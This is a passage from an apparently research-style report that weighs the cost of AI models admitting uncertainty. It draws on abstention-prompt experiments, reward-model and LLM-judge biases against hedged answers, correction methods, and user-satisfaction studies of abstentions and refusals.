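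On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, the prompt cut the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. The published rates imply that, per 100 questions, it gave 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and withheld 9 that would have been right and 35 that would have been wrong. Compared with answering everything, this breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.25 times the value of a right one, so the abstentions were well chosen. Yet under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini earned about 34 points, less than the 40 it would have earned by always abstaining.

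Zong and colleagues also varied the payoffs. With a simpler prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. The share was 47% after the penalty for a wrong answer was increased from 1 point to 100, although the model should then have answered only when it was almost certain. Increasing the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 raised the share of wrong answers withheld to 78%, and the share of right answers withheld from 10% to 32%. The model still answered roughly 43% of the questions, although no answer could earn more than 1 point.

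In both studies, models responded much more to being allowed to abstain than to the exact value of abstaining. Their responses to the same option also differed greatly. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to write "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. The loss of right answers with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the loss with another, and a large loss may come from a badly placed cut-off that a developer could correct.

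### Four parts of the cost

The calculation includes the right answers lost and a general penalty for abstaining. It leaves out how people react to hedges and how training affects the rest of the model. These four parts make up the total loss of usefulness from admitting ignorance, and each requires different evidence.

1. Right answers lost. This is the cost of over-abstention, and researchers can measure it by making the model answer anyway, as Zong and colleagues did.
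2. Dislike of non-answers. Users may resent an abstention even when the only alternative was a wrong answer. This is one component of a. The other is the time they spend looking elsewhere, which a satisfaction rating may miss and a timed task would catch.
3. Dislike of doubtful wording. A hedge can make a right answer less welcome. The same hedge may prompt a check that catches an error, so people could rate hedged answers lower and still make better decisions with them.
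4. Damage to unrelated abilities. Training that teaches abstention changes the model's parameters and could make it worse at writing code or following instructions. A prompt such as I-CALM leaves the parameters alone, so this cost applies only to training.

A fall in a test score can combine the first and last of these. If a model drops from 60 right answers to 55 after training, it may be withholding five answers it could still give, or it may have lost the ability to give them. A lower cut-off would recover the answers only in the first case. Moon checked this by telling his fine-tuned model never to abstain. Its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than before training, so the training had not removed the facts it was withholding.

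## Whether reward models penalise stated uncertainty

Researchers can test whether a reward model penalises stated uncertainty by adding a few words of doubt to a response, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing the scores. In most published tests, the score falls. This could mean that people find hedged answers less useful, or only that certain words lower the score.

### From pairwise choices to a reward

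A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone chose one and rejected the other. The model converts the gap between two rewards into a probability that people would choose response A over response B:

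P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected response has the higher reward. The term σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is preferred. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

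This procedure doesn't check whether a response is true. If people tended to reject hedged responses, the reward model can fit the data better by lowering the reward for words of doubt. The same can happen if the hedged responses were worse for some other reason, such as containing more mistakes.

The next stage can greatly amplify a slight bias. The developer trains the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behavior. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. A reward gap of d between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(d/β).

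Suppose people choose "24.8" over "probably about 24.8" 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Suppose also that the language model starts out giving the two versions equally often.

| β | Odds of the plain version multiplied by | Plain version after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With a β of 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used in an experiment, the hedged version would almost disappear. Real training stops well short of the ideal result, so these figures show how far the bias could grow and are not predictions.

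### Early evidence from a single reward model

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with responses built from 30 phrases that language models often use, such as "I think it's". They also asked 25 people to play a trivia game in which an AI began its answer with one of these phrases. The players decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

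| Wording | Mean reward | How often players relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Words of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
| Words of doubt | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored statements with words of certainty much lower than plain statements, although players relied on both about equally. So it wasn't simply rewarding confidence. It scored plain statements 5.9 points higher than statements with words of doubt, which implies that people would choose the plain wording 99.7% of the time.

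Zhou and colleagues then examined annotators' choices in four datasets used to train this reward model. Words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected response, so a response containing words of doubt was chosen about 47% of the time. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators therefore showed no preference for certainty but a small bias against doubt. In direct comparisons, they chose responses with words of doubt 9% less often than plain ones.

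The large difference between a preference of 47% to 53% and one of 0.3% to 99.7% may come partly from the test, because a bare phrase like "I think it's" is unlike anything in the training data. The annotators' bias is also hard to interpret, because the pairs differed in content as well as wording, and a writer who hedges may well be less likely to be right. One of the four datasets appears from its name to be synthetic, so its labels may not be human judgments.

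The researchers also compared models before and after preference training. The earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more words of doubt than of certainty, and the later versions did the opposite. This fits the idea that reward models pass on a bias against stated uncertainty, but the training changed many other things too.

### Confidence scores, and two ways to correct the bias

Leng and colleagues tested confidence stated as a number instead of a phrase. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is labelled as better, and compared two copies of the same response. One copy stated a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10, and the other stated 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the response was the worse one of its pair.

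The researchers tried two corrections. One of them, PPO-M, is named after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and trains the reward model further on responses with confidence scores attached. The reward model learns to give a chosen response more reward when its confidence score is high, and a rejected response more reward when its score is low.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its output. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining response, and compares that reward with a running average of recent rewards. With the settings in the paper, the adjusted reward is:

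adjusted reward = average + 2s × (reward − average)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Full confidence doubles the reward's distance from the average in either direction, and zero confidence brings the reward back to the average. The rule's flaw is that it gives the language model no incentive to report intermediate confidence, such as 60%. Because the adjusted reward is linear in s, the model does best by claiming full confidence whenever it expects an above-average reward and zero confidence whenever it expects a below-average one.

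The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first three measures come from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUROC again measures discrimination, where 0.5 is chance level. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard test open-ended responses, which a language model grades.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
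|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Standard PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Standard PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The third row is the best evidence in the study that training can amplify the bias. When the uncorrected reward model scored responses that included stated confidence, the language model's confidence became almost unrelated to whether its answers were right. On maths problems answered without working, AUROC was exactly 0.5, the same as if the model had stated equal confidence every time.

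Both corrections kept most of the open-ended quality that PPO had added. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 lost 0.5 points with PPO-M and 0.9 with PPO-C, compared with standard PPO. Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, lost 0.6 with PPO-M and gained 0.9 with PPO-C. These differences are small and one is a gain, so correcting the reward did little or no damage to unrelated abilities.

The corrections improved calibration but barely changed AUROC, so the models mostly learned to claim less confidence overall and became no better at telling which answers were wrong. Yona and her co-authors consider that ability essential for good abstention. Neither method uses correct answers during training. Both treat a response that people preferred, or that scored well, as right, so training would still reward high confidence in a persuasive error.

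### Five reward models in 2026

Those tests used reward models that developers have since replaced. In *One Bias After Another* (ICML, 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench2. Three are recent models from Skywork, one is from AllenAI, and the fifth is the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, which the paper calls DeBERTa.

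The questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school maths. For each question, the researchers wrote a right and a wrong answer, both in a plain version and in one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four like this:

1. the right answer, stated plainly
2. the right answer with a hedge
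3. the wrong answer with a hedge
4. the wrong answer, stated plainly

The penalty calculation from earlier in the report gives the same order. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a hedge leads the user to check the answer, which subtracts 0.2 points and catches half of all errors. An unhedged right answer then scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer −1.7, and an unhedged wrong answer −3.

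Contrary to this order, the reward models usually scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, and often above the hedged right one. The table gives simple averages over the four datasets. The figures for plain right answers are derived from the other published numbers.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong above plain wrong | Plain right above plain wrong | Hedged right above plain wrong | Fall in accuracy |
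|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 73% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 76% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 75% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 50% | 40% | 9.4 points |

Hedging only the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, from about 66% to 44%, so they picked the wrong answer more often than the right one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but it had picked the right answer only half the time before the hedge was added, which is no better than chance.

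The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a dataset with convincing wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. It did so on 6% of maths questions, so the strength of the bias depends on the subject as well as the model.

Penalising a hedge might be justified if a reward model did so mainly on questions where it could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues checked this by splitting the questions according to whether the reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the split made little difference. Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it had not.

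### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple way to reduce this bias without retraining the reward model. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. The method works as follows:

1. Collect these points for many answers with a hedge and for the same answers without one.
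2. Subtract the average of the plain points from the average of the hedged points. The result is a direction, p, which roughly represents hedging. Scale it to length 1.
3. For each new response with point h, work out how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h_new = h − (p·h)p.
4. Calculate the reward from h_new in the usual way.

If the reward model represents hedging mainly along one direction, the last step can no longer lower the score for hedging. The next table shows the results.

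| Reward model | Hedged wrong above plain wrong, after removal | Fall in accuracy from hedging the right answer, after removal | RewardBench2 accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 60% | 0.8 points | 89.4%, 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 64% | 1.8 points | 85.4%, 86.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 70% | 0.5 points | 79.8%, 79.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 60% | −1.5 points | 69.8%, 69.9% |
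| DeBERTa | 46% | −3.6 points | 26.4%, 24.2% |

The penalty for hedging a right answer nearly vanished, and in two models it became a small bonus. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of task, fell only from 70.2% to 69.8%, and DeBERTa accounts for the fall. The scores also depended more on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B now scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 34% of the time when it hadn't.

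The stable RewardBench2 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the direction changed the top-ranked response in only 257 comparisons across all five models, so the benchmark probably contains few cases in which hedging matters. In those 257 comparisons, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced, with an average of 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4.

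Removing the confidence directions can also discard useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that confidence level correlated with whether the model could answer the question. Removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, apparently because the Llama model had already linked stated confidence with being right. Removing only half of each direction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

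### Whether the fix would survive training

Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards. This matters, according to Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, because a model in training starts to write responses unlike those in the benchmark, and a bias absent from the benchmark responses may appear in the new ones. They prove that no one can tell from a score on a fixed set of responses whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference training and found none with the evidence to rule out the last two outcomes.

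In their own experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from Skywork Llama 8B and deducted points for long responses. The responses became shorter but also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Hedges add words, so a model penalised for length may drop them. A developer could therefore discourage stated doubt unintentionally, even if the reward model was not biased against it.

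The same experiment is evidence that a biased reward model does not always produce an overconfident language model. Without the length penalty, expressed confidence was still at its starting level after 600 training steps, although Skywork Llama 8B had one of the largest biases in the 2026 tests. The language model had already been through preference training, so it may have had few hedges left to remove. But the result fits the figures for Tülu 3, in which preference training raised abstention by ten points. The formula shows the effect of a reward gap if training exploits it fully. In practice, training may mostly reinforce larger differences between responses, such as whether they follow the instructions.

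### Vague answers get the opposite treatment

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models favour vague answers, which suggests that they don't mark down every failure to commit. The paper defines a vague response as one that makes many broad claims and few specific ones. For example, a vague response to a question about the benefits of exercise might mention weight, general health and well-being without explaining any of them or expressing any doubt.

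The researchers had GPT-4o write a vague and a specific version of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Three of the researchers judged the same pairs, because the subject required expertise. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority verdict more than half the time, which is about what random choice would produce.

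A bias toward vague answers matters when a model doesn't know the answer. If an engineer asks for a heating value, "I'm not sure, but I think it's 24.8" gives a figure and a warning, while a paragraph on the many factors that affect heating values gives neither. A language model trained on such rewards could learn to cover gaps in its knowledge with generalities, which are hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this, but they reduced the bias by further training the reward models on about 1,000 pairs in which the losing response had been made vaguer. Disagreement with the human verdicts fell by about 23 points.

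Their results on jargon suggest how a reward model can acquire a bias that people don't have. In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two contained any. Those responses also differed in other ways. When the researchers rewrote responses so that jargon was the main difference, people chose the version with jargon only 21% of the time, but the reward models chose it about 48% of the time. The models had apparently learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality because it often accompanied good answers. They may have learned to treat words of doubt as a sign of poor quality in the same way.

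### Language models as judges

Developers also use ordinary language models to grade responses, as WildBench does. If these judges are biased against expressions of doubt, the bias could affect both test results and training data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response was correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers with and without added words of doubt.

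| Judge | Without words of doubt | With words of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Nine people did the same task on a sample of 100 responses, and hedging barely changed their accuracy, which went from 87.3% to 87.0%.

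Llama 3 70B did well on this test but was much less reliable without a reference answer. When it chose between responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5, it favored GPT-4o 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added words of doubt to GPT-4o's responses. The second task is closer to what a reward model does, since a reward model has no reference answer either.

The bias extends to text written by people. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave language models hedged and confident versions of job interview answers, with the same technical content in both. Llama 70B described 5 of the 11 confident answers as showing exceptional competence or deep understanding, but described none of the hedged ones as showing clear understanding.

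The figures are good evidence that a benchmark score from 2024 or 2025 could fall merely because a model had started to hedge. But all of these judges are now old, and larger models were generally less affected, so the figures are a poor guide to the judges that developers use in late 2026.

### What a lower reward measures

If a model's average reward falls after a developer trains it to express doubt, the model hasn't necessarily become less useful. In the experiments, the score falls even when the answer is exactly the same and only the wording has changed, so the drop may partly reflect wording.

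A reward model that can't determine the right answer, or a judge without a reference answer, might sensibly treat a hedge as a sign of error, because people who hedge are more often wrong. This could explain some of the cases in which an unhedged wrong answer beat a hedged right one. It cannot explain why an unhedged wrong answer beat the same answer with a hedge, since both are equally wrong and the hedged one at least warns the user.

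A hedge can also make a response less useful, since the user may spend time checking a right answer. In the example with a 3-point penalty, a hedge loses 0.2 points if the answer is right and gains 1.3 if it is wrong. Hedging gains points on average whenever the answer has less than an 87% chance of being right. A score that tracked usefulness would fall for hedges on near-certain answers and rise for hedges on doubtful ones, but the uncorrected reward models' scores fell in both cases.

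In a later version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues made the AI use words of certainty with right answers and words of doubt with wrong ones. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look it up. Half the answers were wrong, so relying on every answer would have earned zero. With this wording, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. Yet the words of doubt, which marked the wrong answers, had the lowest reward. Real models can't signal their errors so perfectly, but the example shows a response can have a low reward and still be very useful.

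A fall in reward can still reflect a real loss if the model has also started to withhold right answers or write worse ones. To check, a developer could strip the hedges from the new responses and score them again, much as PPO-C removes the stated confidence before scoring. If the reward returns to its old level, the wording caused the fall; otherwise, something else has changed. This test works only for hedged answers, because removing the expression of doubt from "I don't know" leaves nothing to score.

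### How much of the bias comes from people

Defenders of the commercial view can reply that reward models learned this bias from people. If annotators prefer plain answers, a reward model that gives lower scores to answers expressing doubt is reflecting their preferences, and removing the penalty would make it a worse guide to what customers want.

The annotators' choices support part of this reply. They chose responses with words of doubt less often, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the reward model's behavior to those choices. But the split was only 47% to 53%, and it may partly reflect worse answers in the hedged responses. Such a mild preference cannot by itself justify a reward model that scores a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge 95% of the time, as two of the Skywork models did.

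Ratings by study participants and votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, are better evidence of what people like than human grading against a reference answer. The graders judged whether each answer was correct, not whether they liked it, and someone can mark a hedged answer as right and still find it annoying.

The present evidence best fits the conditional view, that people somewhat dislike stated doubt and reward models exaggerate this dislike. Much of the penalty is a fault in the scoring, as the grading view holds, but better instructions to annotators might not remove all of it, because a reward model can still learn to associate doubt with poor answers even from annotators who don't mind hedging.

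## How people rate non-answers, hedges and wrong answers

Reward models learn from human judgments and exaggerate some of them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in a single sitting. People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with abstentions. Wrong answers ranked in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than right ones.

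### The experiment

The researchers recruited 599 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read 18 questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, and the study's website revealed them gradually, as a live chatbot would.

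A right answer was two short sentences based on a reference answer. To make a wrong one, the models changed important details but kept the text believable. For example, the right answer to whether American lawyers can lie for their clients was no, and the wrong one was that they can sometimes bend the truth. An abstention was the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly the same words. Two of the five groups also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

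After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and estimated how confident the AI was. They also rated the accuracy of every reply except the abstentions. Nobody told them until the end that some answers were deliberately false, so the ratings reflect their immediate reactions. The table shows average satisfaction.

| Group | Right, wrong and abstaining replies | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
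|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 9, 9, 0 | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Rare, no reason given | 8, 8, 2 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Rare, with a reason | 8, 8, 2 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, no reason given | 7, 7, 4 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, with a reason | 7, 7, 4 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants rated abstentions without a reason close to the minimum of 1. Seeing these abstentions had almost no effect on how they rated the other replies. They rated the answers of the AI that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of the AI that never did.

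### What the participants were judging

Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are distinct judgments, and that people may value getting a definite answer for its own sake. The accuracy ratings support a slightly weaker claim, that people prefer an answer that might be right to no answer. Wrong answers averaged about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, just above the midpoint, and right ones about 3.9. Participants had some doubts about the wrong answers but did not, on average, recognise them as false. Looking only at the wrong answers that participants rated as inaccurate would show whether people also prefer an answer they believe is wrong to no answer, and the researchers have published the data needed to do this.

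The study's design probably lowered the ratings for abstentions. The researchers had told participants that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI text, and an abstention gave them nothing to judge. Participants were also asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", which doesn't suit a response that contains no answer.

The questions were also fairly easy, because the researchers had left out obscure topics and trivia. A user would be right to mark down a chatbot that can't say whether tap water is safe to drink. A well-calibrated chatbot would mostly abstain on questions like the one about the heating value of coal coke, where a user might find "I don't know" more reasonable. Some participants may also have taken a bare "I'm unable to answer that question" for a safety refusal, since it doesn't mention ignorance.

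Participants did not choose the questions and had nothing at stake. They were paid about $3 to read about topics such as swallowed gum, so they had little reason to mind being misled. Someone who needs the answer may be more annoyed by an abstention, but may also care much more about whether an answer is true, so the results could be biased in either direction.

### If abstentions had replaced only wrong answers

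Nahar and colleagues found that satisfaction averaged 3.38 across all 18 replies in one group, which had no abstentions, and 3.21 in another, which had rare abstentions with a reason. The loss was about 0.16 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.32, so the true loss could be negligible or twice that estimate.

The abstentions in this experiment replaced right and wrong answers equally often, as they would if a model abstained at random. A calibrated model would mostly withhold wrong answers. Nahar and colleagues did not estimate the loss in that case, but the following calculation does so from their published averages:

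1. On average, the two abstentions replaced one right answer and one wrong one.
2. If both had replaced wrong answers, each participant would have seen nine right answers, seven wrong ones and two abstentions. That is one more right answer and one fewer wrong answer than before.
3. Participants rated right answers about 0.75 points higher than wrong ones.
4. Over 18 replies, this change raises average satisfaction by 0.75/18, or about 0.04 points.
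5. The loss therefore shrinks from about 0.16 to about 0.12.

The next table applies the same method to all four groups, using each group's own ratings. Only the 0.16 figure is published, and the others were calculated from the published averages.

| Group | Loss with abstentions replacing right and wrong answers equally | Loss with abstentions replacing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, no reason given | 0.25 | 0.20 |
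| Rare, with a reason | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Frequent, no reason given | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Frequent, with a reason | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Perfect targeting removes only about a fifth to a quarter of the loss. The rest remains because people rated abstentions about 1.1 points below wrong answers even when the abstentions were rare and came with a reason, so every abstention lowers the average rating, even one that replaces a wrong answer.

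We can convert the satisfaction ratings to the scale of the earlier scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. A wrong answer then scores about 0.6 points when abstentions are rare and come with a reason, and about 0.7 in the other three groups, whereas the earlier rule penalised errors. Training a model to maximise such ratings would produce one that never abstains.

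Immediate ratings also differ little between good and bad abstention. In the 100-question example from the start of the report, the model withholds 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones if it chooses its abstentions well, and 18 right and 12 wrong if it chooses at random. Based on satisfaction ratings from the group that saw frequent abstentions with a reason, abstaining would lower average satisfaction by about 0.54 points in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The difference is only about a tenth of a point, although 79% of the answers the model gives are correct in the first case and 60% in the second.

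These figures could change a great deal if users later found out which answers were wrong. If they lowered their rating of each discovered error to the minimum of 1, wrong answers would on average rate the same as rare abstentions with a reason once users discovered about 54% of errors. To match rare abstentions without a reason, users would have to discover about 89%. The ratings would still understate the harm of serious mistakes, because a five-point scale can't go below 1.

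### Opinions of the AI as a whole

At the end of the session, participants rated the AI on 12 qualities, including competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Nahar and colleagues averaged these answers into a single score from 1 to 5, which did not differ significantly between the five groups. The AI that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28.

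This is some evidence against Xing's prediction that users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. People disliked the individual abstentions but did not think less of the AI for them, even when it declined 22% of the questions. But the trial was short, with 18 questions in about 17 minutes, and participants had no rival chatbot to switch to. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which may have lowered everyone's opinion of it. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which people considered systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made one.

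Ratings varied with people's need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. The researchers measured it with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people one standard deviation above the mean, the AI that never abstained had a clear advantage of 0.41 points. Among those one standard deviation below it, the AIs that abstained were rated 0.24 points higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

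People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points higher for accuracy than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. So the users most likely to prefer a chatbot that always answers may also be the ones it misleads most often. But people with a high need for closure did not dislike individual abstentions more than others did.

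Participants were more favourable to abstention in general than in their ratings. Their average response to "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all" was a neutral 3.03 out of 5, while the statement that it is more ethical to refuse than to risk giving false information averaged 4.12. (The paper marks the second statement as reverse-coded, but 4.12 is presumably the score before reversal, because otherwise it would mean that most participants considered guessing more ethical.) People can sincerely approve of abstention and still be annoyed when they don't get an answer, so surveys about whether users want honest AI may underestimate how much they will dislike its non-answers.

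### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids one weakness of the experiment, because its users compare responses to their own questions. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons that each involved a single question. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which categorised 88% of the held-out examples correctly.

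The classifier separates refusals, which give no useful answer, from disclaimers, which mention a limitation but attempt the task. It also separates ethical reasons from technical ones, such as missing information or abilities. A technical refusal is the closest category to an abstention, and a technical disclaimer is the closest to a hedge. In the table, a normal response contains neither a refusal nor a disclaimer.

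| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones, although neither gives the user an answer. Pasch suggests that people see a technical limit as understandable and an ethical refusal as a judgment about them. A study that grouped the two would overstate how much people dislike admissions of ignorance.

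Technical refusals still did badly, but we can't use their win rate to measure how much calibrated abstention reduces a model's usefulness, because Pasch did not know whether the competing response was correct. If one model says it doesn't know and the other gives the right answer, a user should vote for the right answer. To measure the effect of abstaining, we need to compare an abstention with the wrong answer that the same model would otherwise have given.

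The conclusion could change completely depending on how often the competing normal responses were right, which Pasch's data don't show. Suppose users never preferred a refusal to a right answer. If the normal responses were right 70% of the time, the 13% win rate would mean that technical refusals beat wrong answers 43% of the time. That could easily be more often than they lost to them, since many votes are ties. If the normal responses were right only half the time, technical refusals would have beaten wrong answers 26% of the time. The ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment make the lower figure more likely, at least for users who can't spot the error.

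The technical category also combines refusals caused by missing knowledge with those caused by missing tools. In one of Pasch's examples, the model declines to give the current gold price because it has no access to live data. Even a perfectly calibrated model would need a price feed to answer, so training a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge wouldn't change how often it gives this kind of refusal. Votes on these refusals are therefore weak evidence of the effect of such training.

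### Hedges cost less than abstentions

The experiment did not include hedged answers, but the Chatbot Arena votes give some idea of how people react to them. Technical disclaimers won 30% of comparisons, 6 percentage points less than normal responses, while technical refusals won 20 points less than normal responses. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of both responses and how closely each resembled the prompt, Pasch estimated that a technical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 9.8 points, a little under half the 21.4-point reduction for a technical refusal.

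This supports the conditional view's claim that hedging reduces usefulness less than abstaining does. The 9.8-point gap may overstate how much people dislike doubtful wording, because the model that added a disclaimer may have had less relevant knowledge and written a worse answer. Question difficulty can't explain the gap, since both models in a comparison received the same prompt. The technical disclaimer category also mixes general remarks about what an AI can do with doubts about a particular answer, such as a warning that a predicted football lineup might be wrong.

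Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that any hedge might lower a rating by making the AI seem less confident. The more confident participants thought the AI was, the more satisfied they were with its reply, with an average correlation of 0.64 for right answers and 0.51 for wrong ones (1 would be a perfect correlation). Some of this must reflect participants' own beliefs, since someone who thinks an answer is right will probably both like it and assume the AI was sure of it. Perceived confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with the rating of the AI as a whole, so seeming less sure may lower an AI's overall rating only a little.

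Research on human advisers is also fairly encouraging. Nahar and colleagues cite work showing that people don't necessarily react badly when advisers communicate uncertainty, and other work showing that advisers sometimes seem more expert when their confidence varies between predictions. Varying confidence suggests that an adviser can tell which predictions are more reliable. If the same is true of chatbots, a model that hedges selectively would lose less respect than one that attaches the same warning to every answer. But participants did not draw that conclusion from selective abstention, so the effect may not carry over.

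The exact wording of a hedge may matter too. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study in which first-person expressions such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. That helps people when the answer is wrong but hurts them when it is right, so a rating alone can't show whether the phrase helped.

### Reasons, wording and frequency

Giving a reason was the most effective way to soften an abstention in the experiment. When abstentions were rare, it raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, closing about 39% of the satisfaction gap between an abstention and a wrong answer. Whether the reason was missing or conflicting information made no difference. Participants did not think the AI was significantly more confident when it gave a reason, so the improvement probably didn't come from the AI sounding more confident.

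One explanation is that the reason showed people the model was admitting ignorance, not refusing on safety grounds. The Chatbot Arena votes fit this, since technical refusals did better than ethical ones. The votes also suggest that people mind a refusal less when they can see why the model gave it. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, and 7% when it had not.

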